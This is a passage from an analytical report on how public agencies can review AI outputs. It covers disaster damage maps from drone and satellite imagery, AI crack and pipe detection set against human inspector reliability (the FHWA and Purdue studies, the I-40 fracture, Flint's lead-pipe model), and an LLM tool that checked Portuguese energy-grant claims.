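The model also needs the location of each building, which it gets from outlines in an existing database. If an outline is a few metres off, the model may grade a strip of lawn or part of the neighbour's roof. Manzini and colleagues write that misalignment "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%", but the companion paper shows that this figure is the share of labels that differed between two runs of the model on the full-resolution Dekle Beach imagery, one with corrected outlines and one without. Nobody compared either set of labels with the true damage, so the figure doesn't measure lost accuracy. On the test buildings from earlier disasters, uncorrected outlines lowered the macro F1 only from 0.511 to 0.492.

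The harm probably depends on how far off the outlines are in a given place. A person can see this at a glance and fix it with fairly little work. At Dekle Beach, 13 manual adjustments corrected 46 outlines.

#### What the users wanted

The research team later trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about the model's evaluation. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing products and procedures. That concern was well founded, because during Debby the emergency operations centre had one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded, and the researchers had to add spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. Of the 21 practitioners who answered a survey after the training, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

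A manager with no map may sensibly accept a rough one without asking about its F1 score, so an agency can't count on the people who receive the map to question the labels. In Florida, the researchers' inspection was the only planned check on accuracy.

The two papers on the deployment do not report how many labels the inspectors changed, so it is unclear how well they caught errors. Manzini and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not collect meaningful measures of the system's impact, so it is unknown whether the labels helped managers act sooner or make better decisions.

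Waiting for imagery caused more delay than the inspection did. After every flight, about a day passed before the researchers could get the imagery, while the model took 18 minutes and a careful inspection would take a few hours. That wait may soon disappear. Manzini and Gottron's *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* describes the system's successor, CLARKE, which runs on an ordinary laptop without a connection and gives results in under ten minutes. Once the day's wait is gone, the human check will be the slowest step and the obvious one to cut. The developers want the system to work without their oversight, since they can't attend every disaster. County staff who take over will need to recognise a shrunken image or a shifted outline, because the model will label both without any warning.

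### What a picture from above can show

The model's test score measures agreement with people who looked at the same photographs, and those people often disagree with each other. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, traced 74,128 building labels, most of them made by high-school students, through two rounds of review. One reviewer approved, corrected or rejected each image, and then a committee discussed the results and decided the final labels.

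| Image source | Labels the committee changed before any review | Labels it still changed after one review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | Not recorded | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

For aircraft and satellite images, a single reviewer removed a little under half of the disagreement with the committee. When reviewers changed a label, the committee usually kept their version (83 percent for aircraft and 77 percent for satellite). Reviewers mostly erred by failing to change labels. The committee revised a fifth of the satellite labels that reviewers had left unchanged, and in all three kinds of imagery its revisions raised the damage rating more often than they lowered it.

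The labels came from people, so the study doesn't directly measure automation bias, and the committee could also have misjudged the damage to a house. The disasters and the annotators also differed between sources, so sharpness alone may not explain the gap. Still, people who review AI labels do much the same job with the same pictures. A county that works from satellite images should probably have two people discuss the doubtful images, and should worry more about the labels a reviewer accepts than about those she changes.

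#### Why drone and satellite labels differ

*Now you see it, Now you don't* compared drone and satellite damage labels for 15,814 buildings and found that they differed for at least 29 percent. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the researchers got 29 percent by choosing, where they could, an image whose label matched the drone label. When they instead chose images whose labels differed, the figure was 36 percent.

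Labellers using satellite images put about 21 percent more buildings in the "no damage" class than those using drone images, and far fewer in "minor" and "major", but about the same number in "destroyed". The most likely reason is resolution. A satellite pixel covers 30 to 80 centimetres and a drone pixel covers 2 to 5 centimetres, so a patch of missing roof tiles may fill only a pixel or two in the satellite image, while a collapsed house is obvious in both. Ordinary inconsistency between labellers can't explain the difference, because two satellite images of the same building got different labels only 7.4 percent of the time.

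The drone labels may still be wrong, because both cameras look down and neither can see a soaked living room. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) merged "minor" and "major" damage into one class because the two are so hard to tell apart from the air. *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026) similarly cautions that the labels people made for its training images record what the imagery showed, which may not match the physical state of the roof.

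The official scale also shares some words with the scale used for the drone labels but defines them differently. For a flooded house of conventional construction, FEMA draws the line between "minor" and "major" at the height of the electrical outlets in the main living spaces, which an overhead camera can't see. On the drone scale, signs of flooding all around a building are enough for "major", even if the water never came in. The opposite error, which is worse, can happen when the flood drains away before the flight and a house that stood in a metre of water looks untouched. A label therefore can't be safely copied from one scale to the other, even when the word is the same.

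People have already made expensive mistakes of this kind without AI. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, agencies used drone images instead of ground inspections. A National Academies study cited in *Now you see it, Now you don't* found that people mislabelled the images and that repairable houses were demolished as a result. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

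### Satellite maps for whole regions

Satellites cover areas that no drone team could. The UN Satellite Centre has used an AI damage tool in its operations since late 2025. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation unit that leads the project, says the tool has been used in 11 emergencies in nine countries. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the tool gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. The UN Development Programme used the resulting maps to locate debris and estimate the total at about 4.8 million tonnes, and finished its assessment of early recovery needs in days instead of weeks.

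The results closely matched those of human analysts, with an r² between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect score. The analysts also worked from images, so this comparison did not test the tool against damage observed on the ground. The published example compares maps of damage density, so the score probably measures whether the tool and the analysts found damage concentrated in the same places. It does not measure whether the tool assessed a particular house correctly. If the score is the ordinary squared correlation, a tool that found half as much damage as the analysts in every district would still score 1.

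The model's errors don't matter much for estimating debris, because it mainly detects severe damage and destruction, which produce most of the rubble, and errors on single houses partly cancel out over a parish. They matter a great deal for repair grants, since a house the model leaves unmarked may have lost a third of its roof.

The UN tool can generate samples for validation, and analysts can label some buildings themselves to adapt the model to a particular disaster. If they label those buildings from the same satellite images, they will find where the model disagrees with them but not damage that isn't visible in the images. Checks against ground assessments are rare. The largest that *Now you see it, Now you don't* identifies covered 830 buildings and tested only whether a model could tell damaged buildings from undamaged ones. Manzini and Gottron report that a comparison of drone data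 with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian is under way.

### Where to put the reviewers

An agency can place a check at each stage, but they are not equally valuable.

| Stage | Who checks | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagery | The person who runs the model | Date, coverage and sharpness, compared with the images the model learned from |
| Outlines | A mapping specialist | Whether the outlines sit on the roofs in several parts of the map |
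| AI label | A trained checker, or two for satellite images | Doubtful "minor" and "major" labels, and a random share of "no damage" |
| Map | The emergency manager's staff | Whether it shows the source and date, and marks buildings without a usable image as "not assessed" |
| Field visit | Local and state inspectors | The building itself, rated on FEMA's scale before they see the AI label |
| Declaration request | State officials and FEMA | Whether anyone has looked for damage outside the reported list |
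| Individual aid | An official who can change the decision | Evidence from the house and the owner |

The first two checks come before the label. Reviewers should usually spend the first hour on them, so that nobody reviews labels the agency will have to throw away. Dekle Beach had both a shrunken image and shifted outlines.

The map needs its own check because even correct labels can mislead once they are plotted. If the drone's battery ran out before the last three streets, the map must not show those streets the same way as streets without damage. FEMA already asks inspectors to count inaccessible homes separately, and a mapmaker can do the same for homes without a usable photograph. FEMA also warns that incomplete imagery makes its mapping tool's assessments differ from those made in person.

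Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that, at the field visit, the inspector should write down her rating before she opens the AI label. She can also see the waterline, which no earlier reviewer could, so her visit is the best way to correct and test the model, provided somebody compares her ratings with the labels afterwards.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

How much review a label needs depends on what someone will do with it. If a county uses the map to decide where inspection teams go first, a wrong label usually causes a wasted trip or a delay, and the team corrects it on arrival. Such delays can be serious for someone who needs help, but without the map, the county would often set the order of visits from phone calls and guesswork, which also leads to errors. For this use, it may be enough to check the imagery and outlines and look quickly for absurd results. Holding back the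 whole map for hours to correct a few labels could do more harm than leaving them wrong.

However, a priority list can turn into a refusal without anyone deciding that it should. If the 30 days run out before the teams reach the bottom of the list, the declaration request will not include any damage to the houses there.

FEMA asks for visual confirmation and documents before it counts damage as validated, and an official who denies a household's damage claim should need evidence at least as good. A damage label based on aerial images can prompt her to ask questions, but she should base a denial on a visit, photographs taken inside or the owner's records. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, by Congress's auditors, reported in April 2026 that survivors had read requests for more documents as denials, so the letter to the household also needs careful wording.

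An aerial label cannot support a decision that a building is safe to enter. "No damage" means only that nobody could see damage from above, and the label doesn't cover the foundations, wiring or gas line. Reviewing the label more carefully won't help, because the reviewer sees the same roof. Someone qualified has to inspect the building. Demolition decisions also require an inspection, as Lake Charles found out.

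"Destroyed" labels may deserve more trust than "no damage" labels. Drone and satellite images gave similar numbers of "destroyed" buildings, and a house that is plainly gone needs little interpretation, although debris carried in by the storm can confuse both people and models. A county could reasonably use a checked "destroyed" label to start emergency help at once and confirm the details later, but it should not use a "no damage" label to close a file.

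### The houses nobody visits

A wrong "damaged" label tends to be corrected because someone is sent to the house, but no one is sent to check a house wrongly labeled "no damage". The state visits the worst areas, FEMA validates what others have reported, and users of the sister tool for roads largely ignored its labels for clear roads. The county may hear about some missed houses from their owners, but it can't assume that owners who call are typical of those who don't.

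In June 2025, FEMA stopped sending teams door to door to help people apply for aid. According to FEMA, these teams produced less than 2 percent of registrations, but that was still more than 52,000 in the four recent disasters that GAO examined. Officials in one state said the visits had helped people who were old or disabled, lived in rural areas, or had no phone or internet access. Although the teams' job was not to inspect houses, they reached people whose damage might otherwise have gone unreported.

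An invented example shows how large the blind spot can be. A county has 1,000 houses, and 300 of them have damage that an inspector at the door would recognise. The model labels the houses as follows.

| | Really damaged | Really undamaged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled damaged | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| Labelled "no damage" | 90 | 660 | 750 |

This example assumes that the damage is visible in the photograph for 30 of the 90 missed houses, and that the other 60 had water indoors but look fine from above. A checker reviews every image and finds half of the 30 houses with visible damage, slightly better than the single reviewers did in *Looks Can be Deceiving*. For simplicity, the example also assumes that she makes no false corrections and leaves the 40 false alarms for the inspectors.

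The list of damaged houses now has 265 entries. Inspectors visit all of them, confirm 225 and clear 40. The county can truthfully report that 85 percent of its damage labels were right and that a person checked every image, but it missed 75 damaged houses, a quarter of the total. Even a perfect checker would have missed 60 of them, so checking the photographs a second or third time wouldn't solve the problem.

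If the county also sends inspectors to 100 houses drawn at random from the 735 still labeled "no damage", they will find about ten that are damaged. Scaled up to all 735, that suggests about 74 missed houses, close to the true 75. A single sample is imprecise, and ten out of 100 is compatible with anything from roughly 40 to 130 missed houses, but any number in that range would mean that the county's count of 225 is far too low. At 20 houses a day, the extra visits take a team five days on top of the 13 for the flagged houses.

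FEMA would not accept the estimate as validated damage, because nobody has seen the other houses, but the county can use it to decide what to do next. If seven of the ten are on two low-lying streets, inspectors should visit every house there before the county submits its figures. If the ten are scattered, the county could ask all owners to report damage, whatever the map shows, and tell the state that its count is probably too low.

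A smaller sample is better than none, but it can give false comfort. In this example, 30 visits would very probably find at least one of the missed houses. But if a county visits 30 houses and finds no damage, as many as one in ten of the unvisited houses could still be damaged. If it visits 100 and finds none, that upper limit falls to about 3 percent.

The sample has to be random. Inspectors will be tempted to save driving by picking houses next to those already on their route, but damage comes in clusters, so this distorts the estimate. A county that suspects hidden flooding can deliberately sample more houses near the high-water line, as long as it calculates the rate for each zone separately before combining them. It should also reserve the inspectors' time before the storm season, because once the flagged houses are waiting, it will be hard to justify a drive to a house that the map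 shows as undamaged.

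## Inspecting bridges, roads and pipes

Bridge inspectors can touch the steel they are assessing, an advantage over people who rate storm damage from aerial photographs. Agencies that use AI to look for defects usually rely on these inspectors to catch its mistakes. Their ability to do so depends first on how many defects they find without AI, which two American experiments have measured.

### How well inspectors do without AI

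The United States has had national standards for bridge inspection since 1971, but nearly thirty years passed before the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested how reliable the inspections were. In the study reported in FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies performed ten tasks on seven bridges. In the routine inspections, they rated the deck, the superstructure that carries it and the substructure below on a scale from 0 to 9.

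On average, each element received between four and five different ratings from the inspectors. FHWA estimated that 68 percent of ratings fall within one point of the average and 95 percent within two. A deck with an average rating of 5 ("fair") could therefore get a 3 ("serious") from one inspector and a 7 ("good") from another. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating elements in good condition lower than FHWA's reference ratings and elements in poor condition higher.

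This spread in ratings makes it hard to judge a review by how the reviewer changes the software's ratings. If software rates a deck 5 and the reviewer changes it to 6, she may have corrected an error or may just rate slightly more generously. If ratings follow the bell curve that FHWA found, two inspectors working separately would differ by two points or more about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who shares the habit of avoiding low ratings might also raise a correct 3.

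Inspectors did much worse at finding cracks. In more than 300 inspections of welded details with small signs of cracking, they correctly identified the cracking 12 times, a rate of 3.9 percent according to FHWA's summary of the study. Seven inspectors made all 12 finds, and the other 37 who completed the task made none. Observers noted that about 40 percent of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look.

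Another task was to find delamination, where layers of concrete have separated inside a bridge deck. Inspectors drag a chain over the surface and listen for a hollow sound. About 19 percent of the deck was delaminated, and only five of 22 teams came within five percentage points of that (six, according to the summary). The average team marked 13 percent of the deck, but the teams disagreed so much about where the damage was that the areas they marked together covered 69 percent of it. When FHWA kept only the areas that five or more teams had marked, those areas covered 21 percent of the deck and matched the true map fairly well. No agency will send 22 teams to one bridge, but the result is a reason to value an extra independent judgement.

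In the later experiment, at Purdue University, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues tested 30 working inspectors on a mock bridge with known cracks (*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, 2019). Most of the cracks were in painted steel, and the inspectors searched for them from a lift 25 feet up.

| How they inspected | Inspectors | Average share of cracks found |
| --- | --- | --- |
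| From the ground | 11 | 4% |
| Within reach, weathering steel | 11 | 11% |
| Within reach, painted steel | 30 | 65% |

The first two figures are probably too pessimistic for real bridges. Beam flanges hid some cracks from anyone on the ground, and rust gradually covered the cracks in the weathering steel (an unpainted steel that forms a protective layer of rust). On a real bridge, traffic would have kept those cracks open. The researchers dropped both parts of the test after 11 inspectors had taken part.

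On the painted steel, the best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks and the worst found 22. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that weren't there, and those who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks. Inspectors had about a 50 percent chance of finding a crack one inch long and a 90 percent chance of finding one five and a half inches long.

All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, though, one of them more than three inches long. Twenty-three inspectors found the smallest crack on the course, a half-inch crack at a rivet hole. Because inspectors tend to miss the same cracks, two people who each find 65 percent of cracks will together find less than the 88 percent expected if their misses were independent.

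Experience didn't help either, and detection fell very slightly with years on the job. The researchers learned from talking to the inspectors that most had seen few real fatigue cracks in their careers. A manager therefore can't tell from a CV which inspector is best at finding cracks. Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test on known cracks.

The 65 percent is probably higher than the rate on an ordinary working day. These inspectors knew the course was about cracks, and there were plenty to find. Cracks are rare on most real bridges, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

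### The fracture on Interstate 40

On 11 May 2021, inspectors found a partly broken steel member on the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. WJE, the engineering firm that had also run FHWA's experiment, located the fracture at a weld in a tie, the box-shaped member that holds the two ends of an arch together (*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, 2021). The bridge stayed closed until 2 August and cost $10 million to repair, according to a presentation by the director of the Arkansas Department of Transportation (Tudor, *National Roadshow Series*, 2022).

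Three days after the closure, ARDOT confirmed that a drone video from May 2019 showed damage in the same area. A consultant had shot the video during a separate inspection task. The local station WREG, citing the findings, reported that the fracture had grown in stages. It began inside the box, where an ordinary inspection could not have revealed it. The drone filmed the second stage, in which the fracture broke through the rest of the plate's thickness.

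Anyone close to the outside of the tie could therefore have seen the fracture by May 2019. Annual inspections of the bridge's most critical steel took place that September and in September 2020, but neither reported the fracture. ARDOT found that the same employee had failed to carry out either inspection correctly, and dismissed him. The employee, who had been the team leader, said that concerns about the safety of the inspection equipment had kept him from spotting the fracture, but the department rejected this, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* says that the department's own later report also called for new management and a reorganisation of the inspection programme.

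For two years, the picture of the fracture reached no one who acted on it. No AI was involved, but any agency that collects more imagery than it can study may have the same problem. A crack detector run over the old footage might well have flagged the tie, but that would have helped only if the flag had gone to someone responsible for the tie, rather than to a consultant working on a different part of the bridge.

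The inspection reports were also weak because an entry of "no defects" looks the same whether the inspector examined a weld closely or never got near it. If the dismissed inspector's account is right, he needed a way to record "not inspected" that would have triggered a second visit. Requiring him to take a dated close-up photo of every critical weld would have exposed the gap in 2019 if the department is right.

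### What the software does

A crack detector marks the pixels in a photograph that appear to belong to a crack. Given the camera's distance from the surface, it can also estimate the crack's length and width. *Autonome Drohne spürt Risse in Beton-Brücken auf* (2026), from the German science news service idw, reports on an autonomous drone that finds cracks in concrete bridges. A crack detector's score does not account for the function of the cracked part, so a hairline crack in a concrete parapet and one at a weld in a tension member may get the same score. An engineer has to judge how serious each crack is.

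Pavement software identifies cracks, potholes and patches in video from a survey vehicle. It combines their type, severity and extent into a rating for each stretch of road, which the agency uses to plan resurfacing. Counties are trying out such tools, and Henrico Citizen's *AI road asset assessment pilot aids Henrico County Public Works* describes a trial in Virginia. Most errors in a pavement rating do little harm, since a road that gets a slightly wrong rating this year will be surveyed again.

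A camera on a small tracked vehicle films sewer pipes from inside. Traditionally, an operator watches the video and enters a code for each defect, such as a fracture or a mass of roots, along with its distance from the manhole. Software can propose the codes and a grade for the pipe. People can't enter most sewers, so the reviewer usually has only the video the software analyzed, and both will miss a defect hidden by dirty water or a greasy lens.

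An agency can't predict from a single accuracy figure how such tools will perform on its own structures, because the result depends on the material, the camera, the lighting and the size of the defects. The agency should ask how the vendor tested the tool. If a vendor has 2,000 photographs from 40 bridges and sets aside a random 400 for the test, nearly every test photograph will come from a bridge that is also in the training data, with the same stains and concrete. Setting aside all the photographs from eight bridges gives a much fairer test. Researchers similarly tested the building-damage model used in Florida on disasters that were not in its training data. The agency can then repeat the test on a few of its own bridges.

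An agency testing a model also needs to know where the right answers came from. An inspector might record 65 of 100 real cracks, while a model finds 80, made up of 52 that she recorded and 28 that she missed. Measured against her records, the model appears to find only 80 percent of the cracks and raise 28 false alarms, even though all 28 are real cracks. A model that found exactly her 65 would get a perfect score and miss 35 real cracks. For steel, the test should therefore use cracks that someone has confirmed with a dye or magnetic test, and for sewers it should include pipes that a crew has since dug up.

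The same problem affects everyday review. When a model flags a crack that the inspector didn't record, the reviewer will be tempted to trust the inspector and clear the flag. The Purdue results suggest that she shouldn't clear such flags from her desk.

### What US rules require at the bridge

US federal regulations limit how far agencies can hand over highway bridge inspections to software. A qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take an active part "at all times" during an initial, routine, in-depth or underwater inspection (eCFR). The Federal Highway Administration applies this rule to drone inspections too, according to ENR.

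The strictest inspection requirement covers parts like the tie on Interstate 40. Engineers used to call them fracture-critical members, but the term is now "nonredundant steel tension member" (Federal Register, 2022). According to eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*, these are main steel members in tension whose failure may bring down part or all of the bridge because nothing else would carry the load. Inspectors must examine them "hands-on", meaning within arm's length.

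FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) allows proven technology to "supplement but not supplant" inspectors. A drone can't tap concrete with a hammer to hear whether it is sound, or feel how a bridge responds to a passing lorry. If its photographs show a worrying change, FHWA expects the inspector to investigate physically. So even a crack detector that outperformed every inspector at Purdue could not replace an inspector's visit. The inspector could use it to decide where to spend longer, or to get a second opinion after recording her own findings.

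These rules guarantee that a qualified person is present, but not that she will find the crack. The Interstate 40 inspections had a team leader in both years. Team leaders must take an approved course and score at least 70 percent on its final assessment, but the assessment measures how well they understood the course. Campbell and colleagues discuss a practical test that would require inspectors to find 70 percent of the cracks on a mock bridge. The average participant in their own experiment would have failed it.

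The rules also apply only to highway bridges more than 20 feet long that are open to the public. They don't cover footbridges, railway bridges, retaining walls, overhead sign supports, pavements or sewers. They don't require a team leader for unscheduled inspections after a flood or collision, for which each state sets its own qualifications. In all these cases, the agency is freer to rely on images and has a greater need to decide for itself when someone must inspect in person.

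### When Flint stopped using its model

On Interstate 40, people failed to act on evidence they had, while the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a tool that was working. After lead contaminated its drinking water, Flint had to find and replace the lead and galvanised steel pipes that connected houses to the mains. The city had poor records of which houses had them, and the only sure way to find out was to dig.

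Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe a model that estimated the chance of a hazardous pipe at each house and updated its estimates as the results of the digs came in. The city used it in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and chose sites in other ways. MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* gives these figures, which come from the model's developers:

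| Year | How the city chose sites | Houses dug | Hazardous pipes found | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | With the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018 | Without it | 10,531 | about 1,567 | 14.9% |

Crews dug about 1.4 holes for every hazardous pipe they found in 2017 and 6.7 in 2018. Other accounts give somewhat different rates, but all show a very large drop in the share of holes that uncovered hazardous pipes. Water Online (2019) quotes a report on an analysis submitted to a court, in which that share fell from 80 to 21 percent. The figures may differ because the analysis covered a different period or counted the pipes differently.

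Dropping the model may not explain the whole fall in the rate. Crews had already removed more than 6,000 hazardous pipes in 2017, many of them presumably from the most obvious places, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat under any method. Mayor Karen Weaver had also ordered AECOM to check every house on selected blocks, which was bound to uncover more copper. According to Michigan Public (2019), she wanted to excavate every service line in the city to prove which homes had dangerous pipes. AECOM looked at old maps and record cards and checked whether a house had an active water account.

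The court analysis is the best evidence that the choice of sites was also at fault, since it found that the 2018 method did worse than picking homes at random. If the random picks came from the homes still waiting for a check, running out of easy finds can't explain that result. Bridge Michigan reported that the city's reasons for giving up the model "remain unknown", and that the researchers had been working for free and had offered their data to AECOM.

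The mayor's argument was reasonable. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* reports that residents had complained that crews replaced their neighbours' pipes but not theirs. After the water crisis, they had little reason to trust an official estimate. A hole that reveals a copper pipe counts as a failure in the table, but the family learns from it that their pipe is safe. The model did not account for trust, so it was appropriate for a person to do so.

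Flint could have promised to check every house and still used the ranking to reach the most dangerous pipes first, leaving those that were probably copper until last. Families with lead pipes would have waited less, and the others would still have had proof that their pipes weren't lead.

The environmental group NRDC and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had a legal settlement with Flint over the pipes, asked the researchers to analyse the 2018 digs. The city later resumed using the model. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes how the city then sent in its findings so that the model could direct the next inspections. In August 2026 the governor and the mayor marked the completion of the replacement work (State of Michigan, 2026).

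### Who looks, and when

The rules for human involvement should depend on what happens if everyone misses a defect and on whether anyone can get close enough to check. The following arrangement is a starting point.

| Asset | Who checks what the software did not flag | What triggers a closer check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical steel tension members | The inspector, at arm's length, every time | A possible crack in any image, or a weld she could not reach |
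| Other bridge parts | The inspector on her routine visit, and a second person who views a random sample of images | A visible change since the last visit, or ratings two or more points apart |
| Pavement | A crew that rates a random sample of road segments | A sudden change from last year's rating |
| Sewers | An engineer who watches a random sample of whole videos | Footage too murky to judge, or a severe defect under a busy road |

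The person who checks a sample of the unflagged images should not also review the flagged ones, and she should not see the software's results first. Suppose a drone takes 5,000 photographs of a bridge and the software flags 150. Viewing a sample of 250 of the remaining 4,850 at half a minute each takes about two hours. If she finds no cracks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is about 1.2 percent of the unflagged images, or 58 photographs with a crack. That assumes she notices every crack in the sample. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to about 116. An agency that wants to quote such a limit therefore has to measure how often its viewers miss cracks, as well as how often the software does.

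Someone also needs to be responsible for images taken for another purpose. Any drone flight contract can require the consultant to hand over all the footage before the next hands-on inspection and to report anything odd in it. A crack detector is useful for searching old footage, because nobody is likely to pay an engineer to watch hours of video in case a tie appears in the background.

**Hands-on checks.** When an image shows a possible crack in a critical member, nobody should be able to clear it from a screen, whatever the software's score. Someone has to go to the steel, clean it and, if in doubt, use a dye or magnetic test. This will be expensive if the software raises as many false alarms as the inspectors at Purdue did, so the agency may want to raise the threshold for parapets and other parts where a miss would matter less, but it should not raise it for the tie to save money. Until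 someone has made the check, the record should list the flag as open, with a date by which a named engineer must resolve it or restrict traffic.

For a sewer, the equivalent is to clean the pipe and film it again. If the second video is no clearer, the engineer can send a crew to dig, or record the pipe as "not assessed".

An engineer should be free to move a pipe or bridge up the model's priority ranking when she has information that the model didn't use, such as a repair crew's report that the neighbouring pipe is badly corroded. Moving one down is riskier, because the model may have been right and nobody will inspect that pipe or bridge again for years, so a second person should agree. Either way, she should write down the fact she relied on and where it came from. Writing only "engineering judgement" isn't enough, because nobody can later check whether the judgement was sound. A practical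 reason, such as digging up a whole street at once while the crew is there, or a political one, such as a promise by the mayor, can be legitimate as long as she records it.

For lead pipes, the agency can then compare each month how often crews found lead at sites chosen by the model, at sites chosen by staff, and at a few chosen at random. The random digs also keep the model's training data from being limited to houses it already rates as likely to have lead. The comparison takes longer for burst predictions, but crews can record a main's condition whenever they dig for another reason.

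Replacing the whole method is a bigger decision than overruling it at one address, and it should require a trial that uses both methods to choose sites at the same time. Flint dug about 200 holes a week in 2018. If the city had used each method to choose 50 of them, and the rates were close to those in the table, it would have found about 35 hazardous pipes with one method and seven or eight with the other, and it would have seen the difference within days.

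## Processing permits, claims and other documents

A plans examiner can usually check the software's work without a site visit, because she has the same original document on her screen that the tool used. But reading it in full takes the time that the agency bought the tool to save, so someone has to decide which parts she reads.

The answer depends on what the tool was doing. Document software performs four different tasks, and each goes wrong in its own way.

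| Task | A typical wrong output | Can the source settle it quickly? | Review that suits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting a field | An invoice total of €1,245 recorded as €1,254 | Yes, if the tool links to the page | Automatic comparison with a second record, and a random sample |
| Checking completeness or consistency | "All drawings present" when the drainage plan is missing | Yes for a flag, but confirming a pass means repeating the check | A person for every flag, and a random sample of passes |
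| Summarising | No mention that half the objections concern one junction | Only for what the summary contains, not for what it omits | Someone who has read at least part of the original first |
| Drafting a finding | "Meets the height limit", measured from the wrong level | For the facts, but an expert has to redo the reasoning | An official who reaches her own conclusion before reading the draft |

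One application may involve all four tasks, so an agency should plan a review for each kind of output instead of one for the whole tool.

### 80,000 claims for windows and solar panels

Portugal used AI to extract information from documents and check it for consistency in a programme that reimburses homeowners for energy improvements, such as new windows, insulation and solar panels. The grant claims included invoices, property records and official certificates similar to the documents a permit office receives. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), who built the tool, describe it in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*. The programme had a budget of €30 million and received about 80,000 claims and 880,000 supporting documents. Evaluators had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each claim.

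GPT-4o read each document and put values such as the invoice total and the buyer's name into labelled fields. The published prompt gives the model the document and a list of fields to fill, but not what the homeowner typed on her form, so the model can't repeat her figures. The system then compared the model's values with the homeowner's and marked each item "No Verification Needed" if they matched or "Manual Check" if they differed. About 10 percent of the documents were in file types the system didn't support, and it referred those to the evaluator to check by hand. The system processed all the claims in under three weeks, at an average cost of about nine cents each.

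The researchers tested the system on 200 claims, with about 7,000 fields:

- 88 percent of the outputs were correct.
- 5 percent had minor errors, such as misspellings.
- 4 percent were reading errors, where the model couldn't process a file properly.
- 3 percent flagged an error where there was none.
- The share that passed a real error rounded to zero.

The researchers concluded that evaluators could skip manual validation for about 76 percent of the fields. That is less than 88 percent, probably because a correct output can still need human review, such as when the tool rightly reports that two invoice numbers differ. Reading errors were rare per field, as the researchers point out, but each claim had about 35 fields and so averaged more than one error.

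#### What "false positive" means here

Marques and colleagues reverse the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" in detector testing. They use "false positive" for a miss, meaning a real error that the system passed, and "false negative" for a false alarm. The "negligible false-positive rate" in their abstract therefore refers to misses, although many readers will think it refers to false alarms. They also list "false alerts" among the minor errors, so the 3 percent may not include every false alarm.

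The wording matters most in the paper's explanation of how the model was chosen. The paper says the choice "prioritized minimizing false negatives" because such errors add to the manual workload. A false negative usually means a missed error, but the paper uses the term for a false alarm. The model was therefore chosen mainly to avoid false alarms, in a system that tells evaluators they needn't look at the fields where missed errors would be. An agency that buys a similar tool should ask the vendor for two figures in plain words: how many real errors the tool passed, and how many sound fields it flagged.

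The zero could also be the result of rounding. Any rate below half a percent rounds to zero, so the tool could have passed up to about 35 real errors in the test. At that rate, it would miss about 14,000 errors across 80,000 claims. The paper doesn't report how many of the 7,000 fields contained a real error. If only 100 did, 35 misses would be more than a third of them.

A match between two documents also doesn't prove that either is true. In one of the paper's sample reports, an item passes its own check but makes no sense. The application is dated November 2015 and the invoice January 2018, yet the system approves the invoice because the rule required a date after 1 January 2015. The researchers made up the details for illustration, so this isn't evidence of a mistake in the real system. But an evaluator reading the whole claim would probably ask how the homeowner had sent in an invoice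 dated more than two years after the application, while one who skipped the approved fields would miss the problem.

#### Faster work and fewer appeals

After evaluators began using the tool, their productivity rose by 20.1 percent, which the researchers say cut more than two months from the total evaluation time. The gain is useful but much smaller than one might expect from skipping three quarters of the field checks. The test covered only about 35 of the checklist's fields per claim, and evaluators may have kept checking fields they were allowed to skip.

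It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the tool. The researchers compared claims evaluated before and after the tool was introduced, partway through the evaluation. The evaluators had more practice by the time they started using it, and the later claims may have been simpler. The agency could have settled this by having evaluators process a random half of the claims without the tool for a few weeks.

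The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent, and requests for clarification fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that evaluators were making fewer mistakes. They may be right, but people mostly appeal when they lose, so appeals would also have fallen if evaluators who skipped the approved fields overlooked reasons to refuse a claim and more people were paid as a result. The system had also been running for little more than three months when they wrote the paper, so some applicants may not have had time to appeal.

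To tell whether its decisions had become better or just more lenient, the agency would need the share of claims it approved before and after, and the share of appeals that succeeded. It should also have someone re-evaluate a random sample of paid claims from both periods without seeing the tool's marks.

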